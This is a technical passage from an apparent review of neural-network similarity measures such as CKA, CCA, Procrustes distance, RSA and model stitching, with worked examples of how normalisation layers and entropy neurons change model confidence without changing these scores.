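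RMSNorm divides each hidden state by its root mean square, which grows in proportion to the state. As *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes, RMSNorm therefore gives the same result for a state and any positive multiple of it. Multiplying every hidden state by 5 before this layer doesn't change the logits.

The rest of the layer is harmless algebra. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows how to move the subtraction and the gain into the readout without changing any logit. For token t, this gives

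z_t = (u_t · h) / σ(h) + b_t

Here u_t is the token's readout column with the gain and the subtraction absorbed into it, σ(h) is the divisor, and b_t is the fixed contribution of the bias. The division by σ(h) is the only step that cannot be absorbed, because it depends on the input.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) adds that a state with d entries has length √d after the division in RMSNorm. If the hidden states have 4,096 entries, the length is 64 for every token. Two models of the same width therefore have states of equal length after the division, however different their entropies. Scale can make one model more confident only through the gain or the readout. Making the gain five times as large, for example, would make the model more confident without changing CKA.

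A constant shift added after the layer's division gives each token the fixed bonus described above. If the shift is added before the division, its effect on the logits depends on σ(h) and is smaller for inputs with long hidden states.

### A constant that the readout ignores

Because the model divides by σ(h), adding a component that the readout maps to zero can also change the entropy. Suppose a hidden state of length 3 gives logits of (2, 1, 0) in a model with RMSNorm. Adding such a component, of length 4 and at right angles to the hidden state, increases the total length to √(9 + 16) = 5. After normalisation, the original part is three fifths as long as before, so the logits shrink to (1.2, 0.6, 0) and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.99 nats. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 5/3.

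If every input receives the same extra component, centring removes it, so CKA measured before the normalisation layer is exactly 1. After the layer, CKA depends on whether the hidden states were equally long before the addition. A state of length 8 with the same addition has a total length of 8.94, so its logits shrink by only a tenth.

In a four-input example, one network has hidden states (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 8) and (0, −8), and a second network has the same states with a third coordinate of 4 added to each. CKA between them is 1 before the normalisation and 0.93 after it. The second network has higher output entropy on every input whose logits are not all equal in the first network, and the increase is larger for the first two inputs.

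The one exception is a component with equal entries in all coordinates. LayerNorm removes it by subtracting the mean before computing the divisor, so it cannot act as a temperature.

### Entropy neurons

Some language models learn to control their confidence in this way. Each block of a transformer has a feed-forward layer, in which every neuron has a fixed output vector. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation for the current token and adds the result to the hidden state. In 2023 Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 with large output vectors that aligned only weakly with the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently and called them entropy neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

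They were puzzled that the entropy neurons had large output vectors that seemed to do nothing, since training penalises large weights and should have shrunk them. They found that the unembedding of GPT-2 Small, which turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, maps about a dozen of the 768 directions to nearly zero. The entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within these directions.

To test whether the neurons act through the normalisation layer, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with LayerNorm working as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of its full size,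 which means that most of their effect goes through the divisor.

The effect on entropy can be large. When GPT-2 Small processes a 100-token passage twice in a row, its predictions become very confident the second time, because it can copy from the first occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average during the first occurrence, entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the model's loss when its prediction is right and prevents a large loss when the prediction is confident but wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

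An entropy neuron's activation varies from token to token, so it is only partly like the constant component of length 4. Its average contribution has no effect on CKA computed before the normalisation layer, but the variation around that average does, weighted by its variance. If one model's entropy neurons were more active than another's by a constant amount, that model could be less confident on every token without changing this score. The experiments measured loss and entropy, so they do not show how often this happens between real models.

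Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the divisor in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number while fine-tuning the model. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages no longer affected the loss. The model's average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Disabling the entropy neurons is probably only part of the reason. Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is too large for that alone to explain. Some of the drop in entropy may also come from the fine-tuning, since the comparison is with the original GPT-2.

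Entropy neurons also do more than control temperature. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement and then asked them to complete it, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". With 12 entropy neurons fixed at their averages, Phi-1.5 changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese". A change of temperature could not do that, because it keeps the tokens in the same order of probability. Such reversals were rare. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had relied on its own knowledge, 0.4 per cent switched to the false statement, against 0.2 per cent when random sets of neurons were fixed instead. The difference was larger where the first answer had matched neither the model's knowledge nor the false statement, at 2.5 against 0.3 per cent.

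Xu's results suggest one reason for the reversals. Entropy neurons write into the directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and Xu found that these directions affect the choice between the leading tokens even with the divisor held fixed. Their effect on the logits is very small when averaged equally over all tokens, but larger for the two or three leading ones.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether entropy neurons explain why instruction-tuned models differ in confidence from their base models. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To identify the entropy neurons in each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors, then selected the ten of these with the least direct effect on the logits. The base and tuned versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with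 very similar weights, so they concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

That conclusion may be too strong. The study compared the neurons' weights, but a neuron with unchanged weights can still be more active in one model than the other if earlier layers have changed. The selection could also have missed some relevant neurons. Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of the models, had smaller output vectors than other neurons, so a search among the largest quarter would miss many of them. The study does make it unlikely that tuning works by creating a new set of large entropy neurons.

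### Where to measure CKA

CKA can't detect a uniform change of scale or a constant shift at any layer, because the logits change in the same way and CKA is invariant to these changes there too. Whether it detects the other differences depends on the choice of layer or inputs.

| What differs | CKA just before the readout | CKA on the logits | How to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of all hidden states | 1 | 1 | Compare the spread of the logits |
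| Constant shift | 1 | 1 | Compare the average logits |
| Directions of low variance | Near 1 | Low if the readout relies on them | Measure CKA on the logits |
| Readout only | 1 | Usually below 1 | Measure CKA on the logits |
| A few inputs | Near 1 | Often near 1 | Measure those inputs separately |
| Constant that the readout ignores | 1 if the states were equally long, otherwise lower | The same | Measure CKA on both sides of the normalisation |

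Comparing logits is a better way to find differences in low-variance directions than comparing hidden states, because the readout has already weighted each direction by how much it uses that direction. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, CKA is 0.9999 on the hidden states and 0 on the logits. Subtracting each input's average logit first keeps large shifts shared by all the logits, which don't affect the probabilities, from dominating the score.

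Even a CKA of 1 on the logits does not guarantee that two networks give the same output probabilities. The score is still 1 if their readouts differ only by a scale factor or by a swap of two columns. Entropy and KL divergence, computed from the probabilities for each input, both detect the change of scale, but only KL divergence detects the swap.

The score also depends on what a study means by the "final hidden state". Xu uses the term for the state before the final normalisation layer, while *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* uses it for the state after the division. In the four-input example, these two choices give CKAs of 1 and 0.93. The gain can change the score again because it multiplies each coordinate by a different number. To isolate the readout, CKA therefore has to be measured after the gain, immediately before the multiplication by W. If it is measured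 at a middle layer, any later layer could cause the difference in entropy, even if the hidden states at that layer are identical.

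## Related similarity measures and what each one ignores

In the earlier example, two networks have hidden states that agree along a direction with a variance of 100 and are unrelated along a direction with a variance of 1. If the readout uses only the second direction, the networks' outputs are unrelated, yet their CKA is 0.9999. Klabunde and colleagues describe more than 50 ways to compare networks. The other measures covered here give the same pair scores from about 0.05 to 1, and much of the disagreement comes from how much weight each measure gives the low-variance direction.

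### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

ρ_i = max corr(Xw_i, Yv_i)

The score is the mean of the ρ_i or of their squares. In the example, the first and second pairs have correlations of 1 and 0, so both means are 0.5.

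Correlations don't depend on variance, because they divide by the standard deviation of each variable. Kornblith and colleagues write the mean squared correlation in terms of principal components as

Σ_i Σ_j ⟨u_X^i, u_Y^j⟩² / p

where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. This is the numerator of linear CKA with the variances λ left out. CCA also ignores every invertible linear map. In the four-point example, where doubling one axis lowered CKA to 0.86, CCA stays at 1.

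CCA therefore does well on both examples, but it gives noise as much weight as signal. Suppose two layers of 64 neurons agree along ten directions that hold nearly all the variance, and the other 54 directions hold unrelated noise. The mean squared correlation is 10/64, or about 0.16, no matter how faint the noise is. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) points out that different random starting weights produce this kind of noise, mostly in unimportant components.

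Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that CCA also fails when neurons outnumber inputs, because every canonical correlation is then 1. Even with far fewer neurons than inputs, CCA can make unrelated representations look similar. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations of 500 neurons each have an expected mean squared correlation of about 0.5.

Raghu and colleagues proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) in 2017 to remove noise first. It keeps only the largest principal components, usually enough for 99 per cent of the variance, and averages the k canonical correlations between the reduced representations X̃ and Ỹ:

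SVCCA(X, Y) = Σ_i ρ_i(X̃, Ỹ) / k

In the example, the first direction accounts for 99.01 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA drops the second and gives a score of 1. If the second direction had a variance of 1.1 instead of 1, SVCCA would keep both and the score would be 0.5.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, has no cut-off. It weights each correlation by how much the corresponding combination contributes to X:

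PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ_i α_i ρ_i / Σ_i α_i, with α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|

Here h_i is the i-th combination of X's neurons, scaled to length 1, and x_j is the list of neuron j's activations. In the example, the weights have the same 10 to 1 ratio as the standard deviations, so the score is 10/11, or 0.91. Because the weights come from X alone, swapping the two networks can change the score. Rotation can also change it, because a direction spread evenly over 100 neurons gets ten times the weight of an equally large direction in a single neuron.

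### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*)

The last term contains the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For XᵀY, these measure how strongly the two networks vary together along each shared direction. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, centre both representations first, so a constant shift has no effect. A change of scale does. A normalised version ignores scale as well:

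‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

The Procrustes similarity in *Geometric Stability* (2026) reduces to this formula, and *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) uses the name "cosine shape similarity". If we leave out the number of inputs, which cancels, the singular values in the example are 100 and 0 and each representation has a length of √101. The similarity is therefore 100/101, or about 0.99.

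*Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that CKA is higher because it sums the squares of the singular values, whereas Procrustes sums the values themselves. The large direction counts as much as the small one in CCA, 10 times as much in PWCCA, 100 times in Procrustes and 10,000 times in CKA. Cloos and colleagues saw this effect when they optimised synthetic data to match a target with one large and one small component. The small component appeared at a much lower score when they maximised Procrustes similarity than when they maximised CKA.

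A score of 0.99 is still high for two networks with unrelated outputs. Procrustes detects differences better when they are spread over many small directions. If the networks share one direction of variance 100 and each has 100 unrelated directions of variance 1, rather than a single unrelated direction, CKA is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, but Procrustes similarity is only 100/200, or 0.5. Mean squared CCA is 1/101, or 0.01.

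This example helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a CKA near 1 implies a high Procrustes similarity. Cloos and colleagues found in one dataset that a high Procrustes similarity implied a high CKA, but not the reverse. The proof concerns scores very close to 1, and with the 100 small directions in this example, even a CKA of 0.99 is not close enough to guarantee a high Procrustes similarity.

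Williams and colleagues prefer distances that obey the triangle inequality: two networks can't be further apart than the sum of their distances to a third. Procrustes distance obeys it and CKA does not, although the angle whose cosine is CKA does. This matters most for sorting large collections of networks into groups. They also define a family of measures between Procrustes and CCA, by replacing each centred X with

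X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

before rotating. At α = 1 this leaves X alone and gives Procrustes. At α = 0 it gives every direction the same variance, and the result is a form of CCA.

### Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. It begins as CKA does, with a table for each network that compares every pair of inputs. It then lists the entries below the diagonal of each table and measures how well the two lists agree:

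RSA(X, Y) = s(v(S), v(S′))

S and S′ are the tables, v turns a table into a list, and s is often a rank correlation.

RSA ignores different changes depending on the measure used to fill in its tables. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the correlation between two inputs' hidden states, taken across neurons. A rotation of the hidden states can change this correlation. A constant shift is sure to leave it unchanged only if the shift adds the same number to every neuron, although Klabunde and colleagues list this version of RSA as unaffected by constant shifts. For example, the hidden states (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) have a correlation of 0, but adding (10, 0, −10) to both raises it to 0.985.

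RSA is closely related to CKA when its tables contain squared distances. The squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, where K is the centred Gram matrix. Centring the rows and columns of the table removes the first two terms and leaves −2K_ij, so the cosine between two centred tables is exactly CKA.

Centred kernel distance (CKD) takes the difference between the centred Gram matrices instead of the angle:

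CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Xiong and colleagues gave this metric its name, but note that the metric is older and that Harvey and colleagues had linked it in 2024 to the signals that linear decoders recover. Xiong and colleagues divide each Gram matrix by its number of neurons, a factor that cancels in CKA but not in this metric.

CKD has no final normalisation, so it depends on scale. If every hidden state becomes five times as long, the entries of the Gram matrix grow 25-fold. CKA between the old and new representations is 1, while CKD is 24 times the length of the original Gram matrix. CKD is no better than CKA at detecting differences in low-variance directions. In the low-variance example, it is only 1.4 per cent of the length of either Gram matrix, whereas the Procrustes distance is 14 per cent of the length of either representation. CKD's main advantage is that its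 square has an unbiased estimator, whereas CKA and squared Procrustes distance do not.

### Nearest neighbours

Another approach is to compare only which inputs lie close together. Let N_X(i) be the k nearest neighbours of input i in the first network and N_Y(i) those in the second. The overlap is

(1/N) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|

Rotating or uniformly scaling a network's representations does not change the nearest-neighbour similarity score. Adding a constant shift does not change it either if neighbours are found by Euclidean distance, but it can if they are found by cosine similarity, which is the more common choice.

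Suppose the low-variance example has 10,000 inputs with normally distributed positions, and k is 10. A typical input's ten nearest neighbours are so close that they must match it along both directions. Since the second direction is unrelated in the two networks, only about one neighbour in ten is the same, and the overlap is roughly 0.05. With 1,000 inputs, about three in ten would be the same. Neighbour overlap can therefore be very sensitive to low-variance directions, but how sensitive depends on how densely the inputs fill the space.

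Huh and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2024, in what Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, describe as an extension of CKA based on mutual nearest neighbours. The measure, CKNNA, is

A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) · A(L, L)), with A(K, L) = Σ_ij m_ij K_ij L_ij

where m_ij is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both networks, and 0 otherwise. As k grows to include all the inputs, the score approaches CKA.

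Local measures can miss differences in the overall layout. Islam and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a sheet rolled into a spiral and from one bent into an S. CKA with a wide RBF kernel gave the pair a low score, while versions restricted to near neighbours detected the similarity. When the researchers moved two clusters apart, their neighbour-based measure settled at a fairly high value and CKA fell. That stability can be a drawback when comparing confidence. If the clusters are two classes and the readout separates them, moving them apart widens the gap between the logits and lowers the entropy, even if every input keeps the same neighbours.

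Comparing neighbours can also show whether one representation contains more information than the other. One measure finds each input's nearest neighbour in network A and averages that neighbour's rank among the input's neighbours in B. For N inputs, twice this average divided by N − 1 is near 0 if A predicts B's neighbourhoods well and about 1 if it doesn't predict them at all. Swapping A and B can change the result. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, used a related measure on a linear and a nonlinear network trained on the same data. The nonlinear network's neighbourhoods predicted the linear network's better than the reverse, although the linear network usually made smaller errors on new data. CKA has the same value in both directions, so it can't detect this asymmetry.

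### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can use the hidden states of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) writes the combined model as

h = g_{>j} ∘ T ∘ f_{≤i}

where f_{≤i} is the first i layers of network A, g_{>j} is everything after layer j in network B, and T is a connecting layer. Researchers usually freeze both networks, train only T, and compare the accuracy of the combined model with that of B. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), a single affine layer (a matrix plus a constant) was often enough to join image networks trained from different starting weights without much loss of accuracy.

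A direction matters in stitching only if B's later layers use it, however much variance it has. In the low-variance example, suppose T is the linear map that best predicts B's hidden states from A's. It reproduces the first direction perfectly and predicts nothing about the second, so it explains about 99 per cent (100/101) of the variance. But B's readout uses only the second direction, so the stitched model gives both classes a probability of one half on every input.

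Stitching can also give different results depending on which model comes first. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched together small language models with different activation functions, the nonlinear step inside each layer. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which its designers hoped would make neurons easier to interpret. Feeding SoLU hidden states into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They also stitched each model to itself, because training may not find the best T even when that T would leave the hidden states unchanged. Both mixed pairs did worse than GeLU stitched to itself, so imperfect training alone is unlikely to explain the increase in loss.

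The weakness of the method is that a trained T can perform part of the task itself. In the low-variance example, suppose the correct class depends on the sign of an input's position along the first direction. B's readout does not use that direction, so B performs at chance. T can learn to copy A's first direction onto B's second, which makes the stitched model classify every input correctly even though the two networks are no more alike than before.

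Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that stitched image networks could be very accurate even when the two layers were far apart, provided that A's layer came later in its network than B's did in its own. They suspect that T finds new hidden states that happen to work instead of reproducing B's usual ones. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that training T on the task can produce hidden states far outside B's normal range that still perform well. As an alternative, it examines direct matching, which fits T to B's hidden states instead of to the task, as in the low-variance example.

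If two models started from the same pretrained network, it may be possible to leave out T. Brown and colleagues did this with fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT. Swapping early layers barely reduced accuracy, but joining two copies late in the network reduced it considerably if one relied on syntax and the other on shared words. Leaving out T at the last hidden state gives a readout swap, in which B's readout decodes A's hidden states directly.

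### The measures side by side

"Yes" in the table means the change leaves the score unchanged. RSA here uses squared distances and a linear correlation, and the neighbour measures use ordinary distance. The last column gives the result for the low-variance example.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scale | Constant shift | Any invertible linear map | Weight of a direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
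| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Variance squared | 0.9999 |
| CCA, mean squared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same components | Equal above the cut-off, none below | 1 |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | Yes | No | Roughly the standard deviation | 0.91 |
| Procrustes similarity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Variance | 0.99 |
| Procrustes distance, centred | Yes | No | Yes | No | Variance | 14% of the representation's length |
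| RSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Roughly variance squared | About 0.9999 |
| CKD | Yes | No | Yes | No | Variance squared | 1.4% of the Gram matrix's length |
| Neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on density of inputs | About 0.05 |
| CKNNA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on density of inputs and k | Depends on k |
| Stitching, trained affine T | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on use by later layers | Chance, if T matches hidden states |

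### Which measures register a difference in temperature

If a similarity measure s ignores uniform scale, then s(aX, Y) = s(X, Y) for every positive number a. Setting Y = X and a = 5 shows that a network gets the same score when compared with an exact copy as when compared with a copy whose final hidden states are five times as long. The measure can't detect the resulting difference in confidence, whatever kernel, neighbours or weights it uses, even when it is applied to the logits.

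Procrustes distance, CKD and HSIC are sensitive to differences in the length of the hidden states entering the readout, but they can still mislead. If one network has longer hidden states and a proportionally smaller readout, these measures show a difference even though the output probabilities are identical. They show no difference when only the scale of the readouts differs.

Subtracting each input's average logit and then applying Procrustes distance or CKD to the logits avoids both problems. But neither measure would detect a swap of two classes, which KL divergence between the output probabilities would detect.

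Stitching can also miss a temperature difference, because accuracy depends only on the top class, which temperature doesn't change, and because a trained T can learn to rescale the hidden states. Detecting the difference by stitching requires leaving T out and comparing probabilities instead of accuracy.

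## What a high score proves about the functions two networks compute

A high CKA proves something about what two networks can do, because a readout can only use what the hidden states contain. But the theorems that show this are about readouts that someone could attach to the hidden states, not the readouts that the networks already have. Theorems about the networks' actual outputs mostly start from similar outputs and derive similar hidden states.

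### CKA as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive linear CKA from a decoding problem. Let a target z assign a number to each of the N inputs, such as the size of the object in each image. A linear readout with weights w turns the centred representation X into a list of guesses, Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

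zᵀXw / N − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards guesses that line up with the target. The second penalises large weights, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz / (Nb), so the guesses are

Xw = XXᵀz / (Nb) = Kz / (Nb)

where K is the Gram matrix. The second network's guesses are Lz / (Nb), and the inner product of the two lists is zᵀKLz, up to a constant. Now draw the target at random, with uncorrelated entries of variance 1. The average of z_i z_j is then 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of zᵀKLz is Σ_ij K_ij L_ij, the same sum as in HSIC. Dividing by the square root of the product of each network's average agreement with itself gives CKA exactly.

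In the earlier four-point example, where the second network doubles one axis, if the target is (1, −1, 1, −1), the first network's guesses are proportional to (2, −2, 2, −2) and the second's to (8, −8, 2, −2). The cosine between these lists is 0.86, which in this case equals the CKA. Both networks separate the inputs with positive targets from those with negative targets, but the second separates the first two inputs much more strongly than the last two.

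High-variance directions dominate because the penalty applies only to the size of the readout's weights. A small weight on such a direction produces a large signal, so the readout relies on these directions most. If the penalty applies to the size of the guesses instead, the problem becomes ordinary least-squares regression, and the same calculation gives the mean squared correlation of CCA. CKA and CCA therefore both measure average agreement between best readouts, but they use different penalties to define "best".

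Harvey and colleagues also relate this average to Procrustes distance. A small Procrustes distance between suitably scaled representations implies a small average difference between the guesses. A small average difference implies a small Procrustes distance only if the two Gram matrices differ in few directions. The two networks in the earlier example share one direction of variance 100 and have 100 unrelated directions of variance 1 each. Their Procrustes similarity is only 0.5, yet the average squared difference between their guesses is about 2 per cent of the average squared size of either network's list of guesses.

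### One task instead of an average

A high average leaves room for targets on which the readouts disagree. For targets of length 1, the worst possible agreement is the smallest eigenvalue of

(KL + LK) / 2

The smallest eigenvalue can be negative. Suppose two networks have one neuron each, and the correlation between their activations is 0.99. Their CKA is 0.98, but if both Gram matrices have length 1, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.005. For the corresponding target, the best readout of one network predicts high values where the best readout of the other predicts low ones.

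The worst case is a harsh test even for two identical networks. Centring makes Kz zero when the target is the same for every input, so the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed 0. A target that at least one network can decode is more informative. In the low-variance example, one such target is each input's position along the first network's second direction. The first network's readout recovers it perfectly, while the second's returns zero for every input, even though CKA is 0.9999.

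The classes in a trained network's task are very different from random targets, which would assign unrelated numbers to two nearly identical photographs of a cat. Harvey and colleagues sketch a version for related targets. The average agreement then becomes the trace of KQL, where Q holds the covariances between the targets of different inputs, and this is no longer ordinary CKA. They also suggest comparing networks on chosen, fixed targets, which would suit someone who cares about one task.

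The network also has its own readout, which may not be the best one by this criterion. Even if it is, the division at the end of the calculation removes the overall size of the guesses, so two networks whose best readouts give logits of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) agree perfectly by this measure. The theorem covers linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers to future work, so it doesn't address output entropy.

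The average also covers only the inputs used in the comparison. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some of them, an extra training term pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5 per cent accurate, and both had an average CKA of 0.976 with ordinary networks. On heavily blurred digits, mean accuracy was 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks and 28.2 per cent for the specialised ones, a small difference that the CKA scores did not reflect.

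### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how far a network's function constrains its hidden states. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, which are simple enough to solve completely. These networks turn an input x into the hidden state xW₁ and then the output xW₁W₂. The second layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of the hidden states, and many of these transformations change the Gram matrix. The first layer can also pass on features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels or ignores them. Braun and colleagues derived a formula that describes every set of weights that solves a given task. To show how much freedom it allows, they chose weights for which the hidden states of a set of items, plotted together, formed the outline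 of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden representations but make the same predictions. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then adjusted the hidden states of 1,024 training images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. This preserved only the predicted class of each training image, but other changes preserve the outputs exactly, such as copying a neuron and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies, or adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero.

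Copying neurons can greatly lower CKA. Suppose a network has 100 hidden neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts, and a second network is identical except that 1,000 copies replace one of the neurons, each with a thousandth of its outgoing weight. The two networks give the same output for every input, but their CKA is 0.11. *Contravariance Theory* includes a proof that duplication alone can push the score arbitrarily close to zero.

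Conversely, changing W₂ alone can make networks with the same representation compute different functions, as in the earlier examples with different readouts. Braun and colleagues also compared networks while varying their weights at random among the possible solutions. Whether one network's hidden states could predict another's depended mainly on which type of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

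### Noise in the weights as a constraint

If representations are so unconstrained, something else must explain why separately trained networks have similar ones. Braun and colleagues tested three possible explanations in linear networks. Two of them, good performance on new data and robustness to input noise, do not restrict the hidden states. Input noise adds an error proportional to ‖W₁W₂‖², which depends only on the product of the two weight matrices and not on how that product is factored.

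Noise in the weights is different. The second layer's noise multiplies the hidden states, and the first layer's noise passes through W₂. If H is the representation of the training inputs and the noise is suitably scaled, the expected error grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The Gram matrix of a network that minimises this sum depends only on the training data, so any two such networks trained on the same data have a CKA of 1.

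This constraint ties the representation to the function, but not completely. Let F be the matrix of outputs, with one row per input. The formulas that Braun and colleagues derive for the most robust networks imply

(HHᵀ)² = FFᵀ

The hidden Gram matrix therefore determines the output Gram matrix, but many different outputs have the same Gram matrix. As with CKA on the logits, swapping two columns of F or rescaling F does not change the score. So even two maximally robust linear networks can have a CKA of 1 and give different answers, or produce outputs that would have very different entropies if a softmax followed.

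In the nonlinear digit networks, adding noise to the weights harmed the versions with rescaled or superfluous neurons more than the original. Versions with copied neurons were harmed less because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Without noise, all versions had the same test error. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights may push networks towards the constrained solutions. But minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² also gives a unique Gram matrix, which generally differs from the one that weight noise favours, so two networks can compute the same function under strict constraints and still have a CKA below 1.

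### From identical outputs to matching hidden states

For networks that end in a softmax, a much stronger link exists at the last hidden layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known theorem about two models that give the same probabilities for every input. Its proof is short. Let h be the final hidden state and w_i the readout column for class i. The softmax denominator cancels when one subtracts two log-probabilities:

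log p_i − log p_0 = h · (w_i − w_0)

Suppose the hidden states have D entries. Choose D classes and put the differences w_i − w_0 side by side in a D × D matrix V. If the second model has hidden states h′ and a matrix V′ for the same classes, equal probabilities mean that

hV = h′V′, and so h = h′V′V⁻¹

One model's hidden states are therefore a fixed linear transformation of the other's. This step requires V to be invertible, and the full theorem assumes that the hidden states span the whole space and that the differences between readout columns do too. The readout condition requires more classes than hidden dimensions, which is normal in a language model but not in an image classifier with ten classes.

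The final hidden states are linearly related here, so their CCA is exactly 1. Their CKA can be lower, because the linear transformation may stretch some directions more than others. The theorem also implies that if no linear transformation connects the final hidden states of two such models, their probabilities must differ on some inputs. A CCA below 1 can therefore prove that two models' outputs differ, but a CKA below 1 cannot.

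Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations. In their construction, each model's hidden states form one cluster per class, and each cluster points roughly along its class's readout column. The classes are arranged in a different order in the second model, so different classes are neighbours. As the readout columns grow longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same class for each input. When the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean CCA correlation between the hidden states never rose above 0.001.

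They saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only two hidden dimensions. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean CCA correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1 nats in each direction. The pair therefore shows that networks with nearly equal test loss can have different representations, but it doesn't show that networks with nearly identical outputs can.

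### Why logits give a stronger guarantee

KL divergence gives little weight to improbable options. Suppose two models each choose between the same two options, and one model gives the first option a probability of one in a thousand while the other gives it one in a million. The gap between the two options' logits differs by 6.9 between the models, but the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. The hidden states have to produce the whole difference in logits, however unlikely the option.

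In 2026 Nielsen and colleagues therefore turned to the logit distance d. To compute it, one subtracts each input's average logit, takes the squared distance between the two models' lists of logits, averages this over inputs and takes the square root. They prove that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Dμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the D directions in which they vary. With 50 hidden dimensions, μ = 0.5 and d² = 1, the mean correlation must be at least 0.96. If μ is 0.01, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore weakest for readouts that nearly ignore some directions, as the unembedding of GPT-2 Small does.

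A small KL divergence can stand in for a small logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero. If every option has a probability of at least τ in both models, with τ below one third, then

d² ≤ 4 (log τ)² KL / τ

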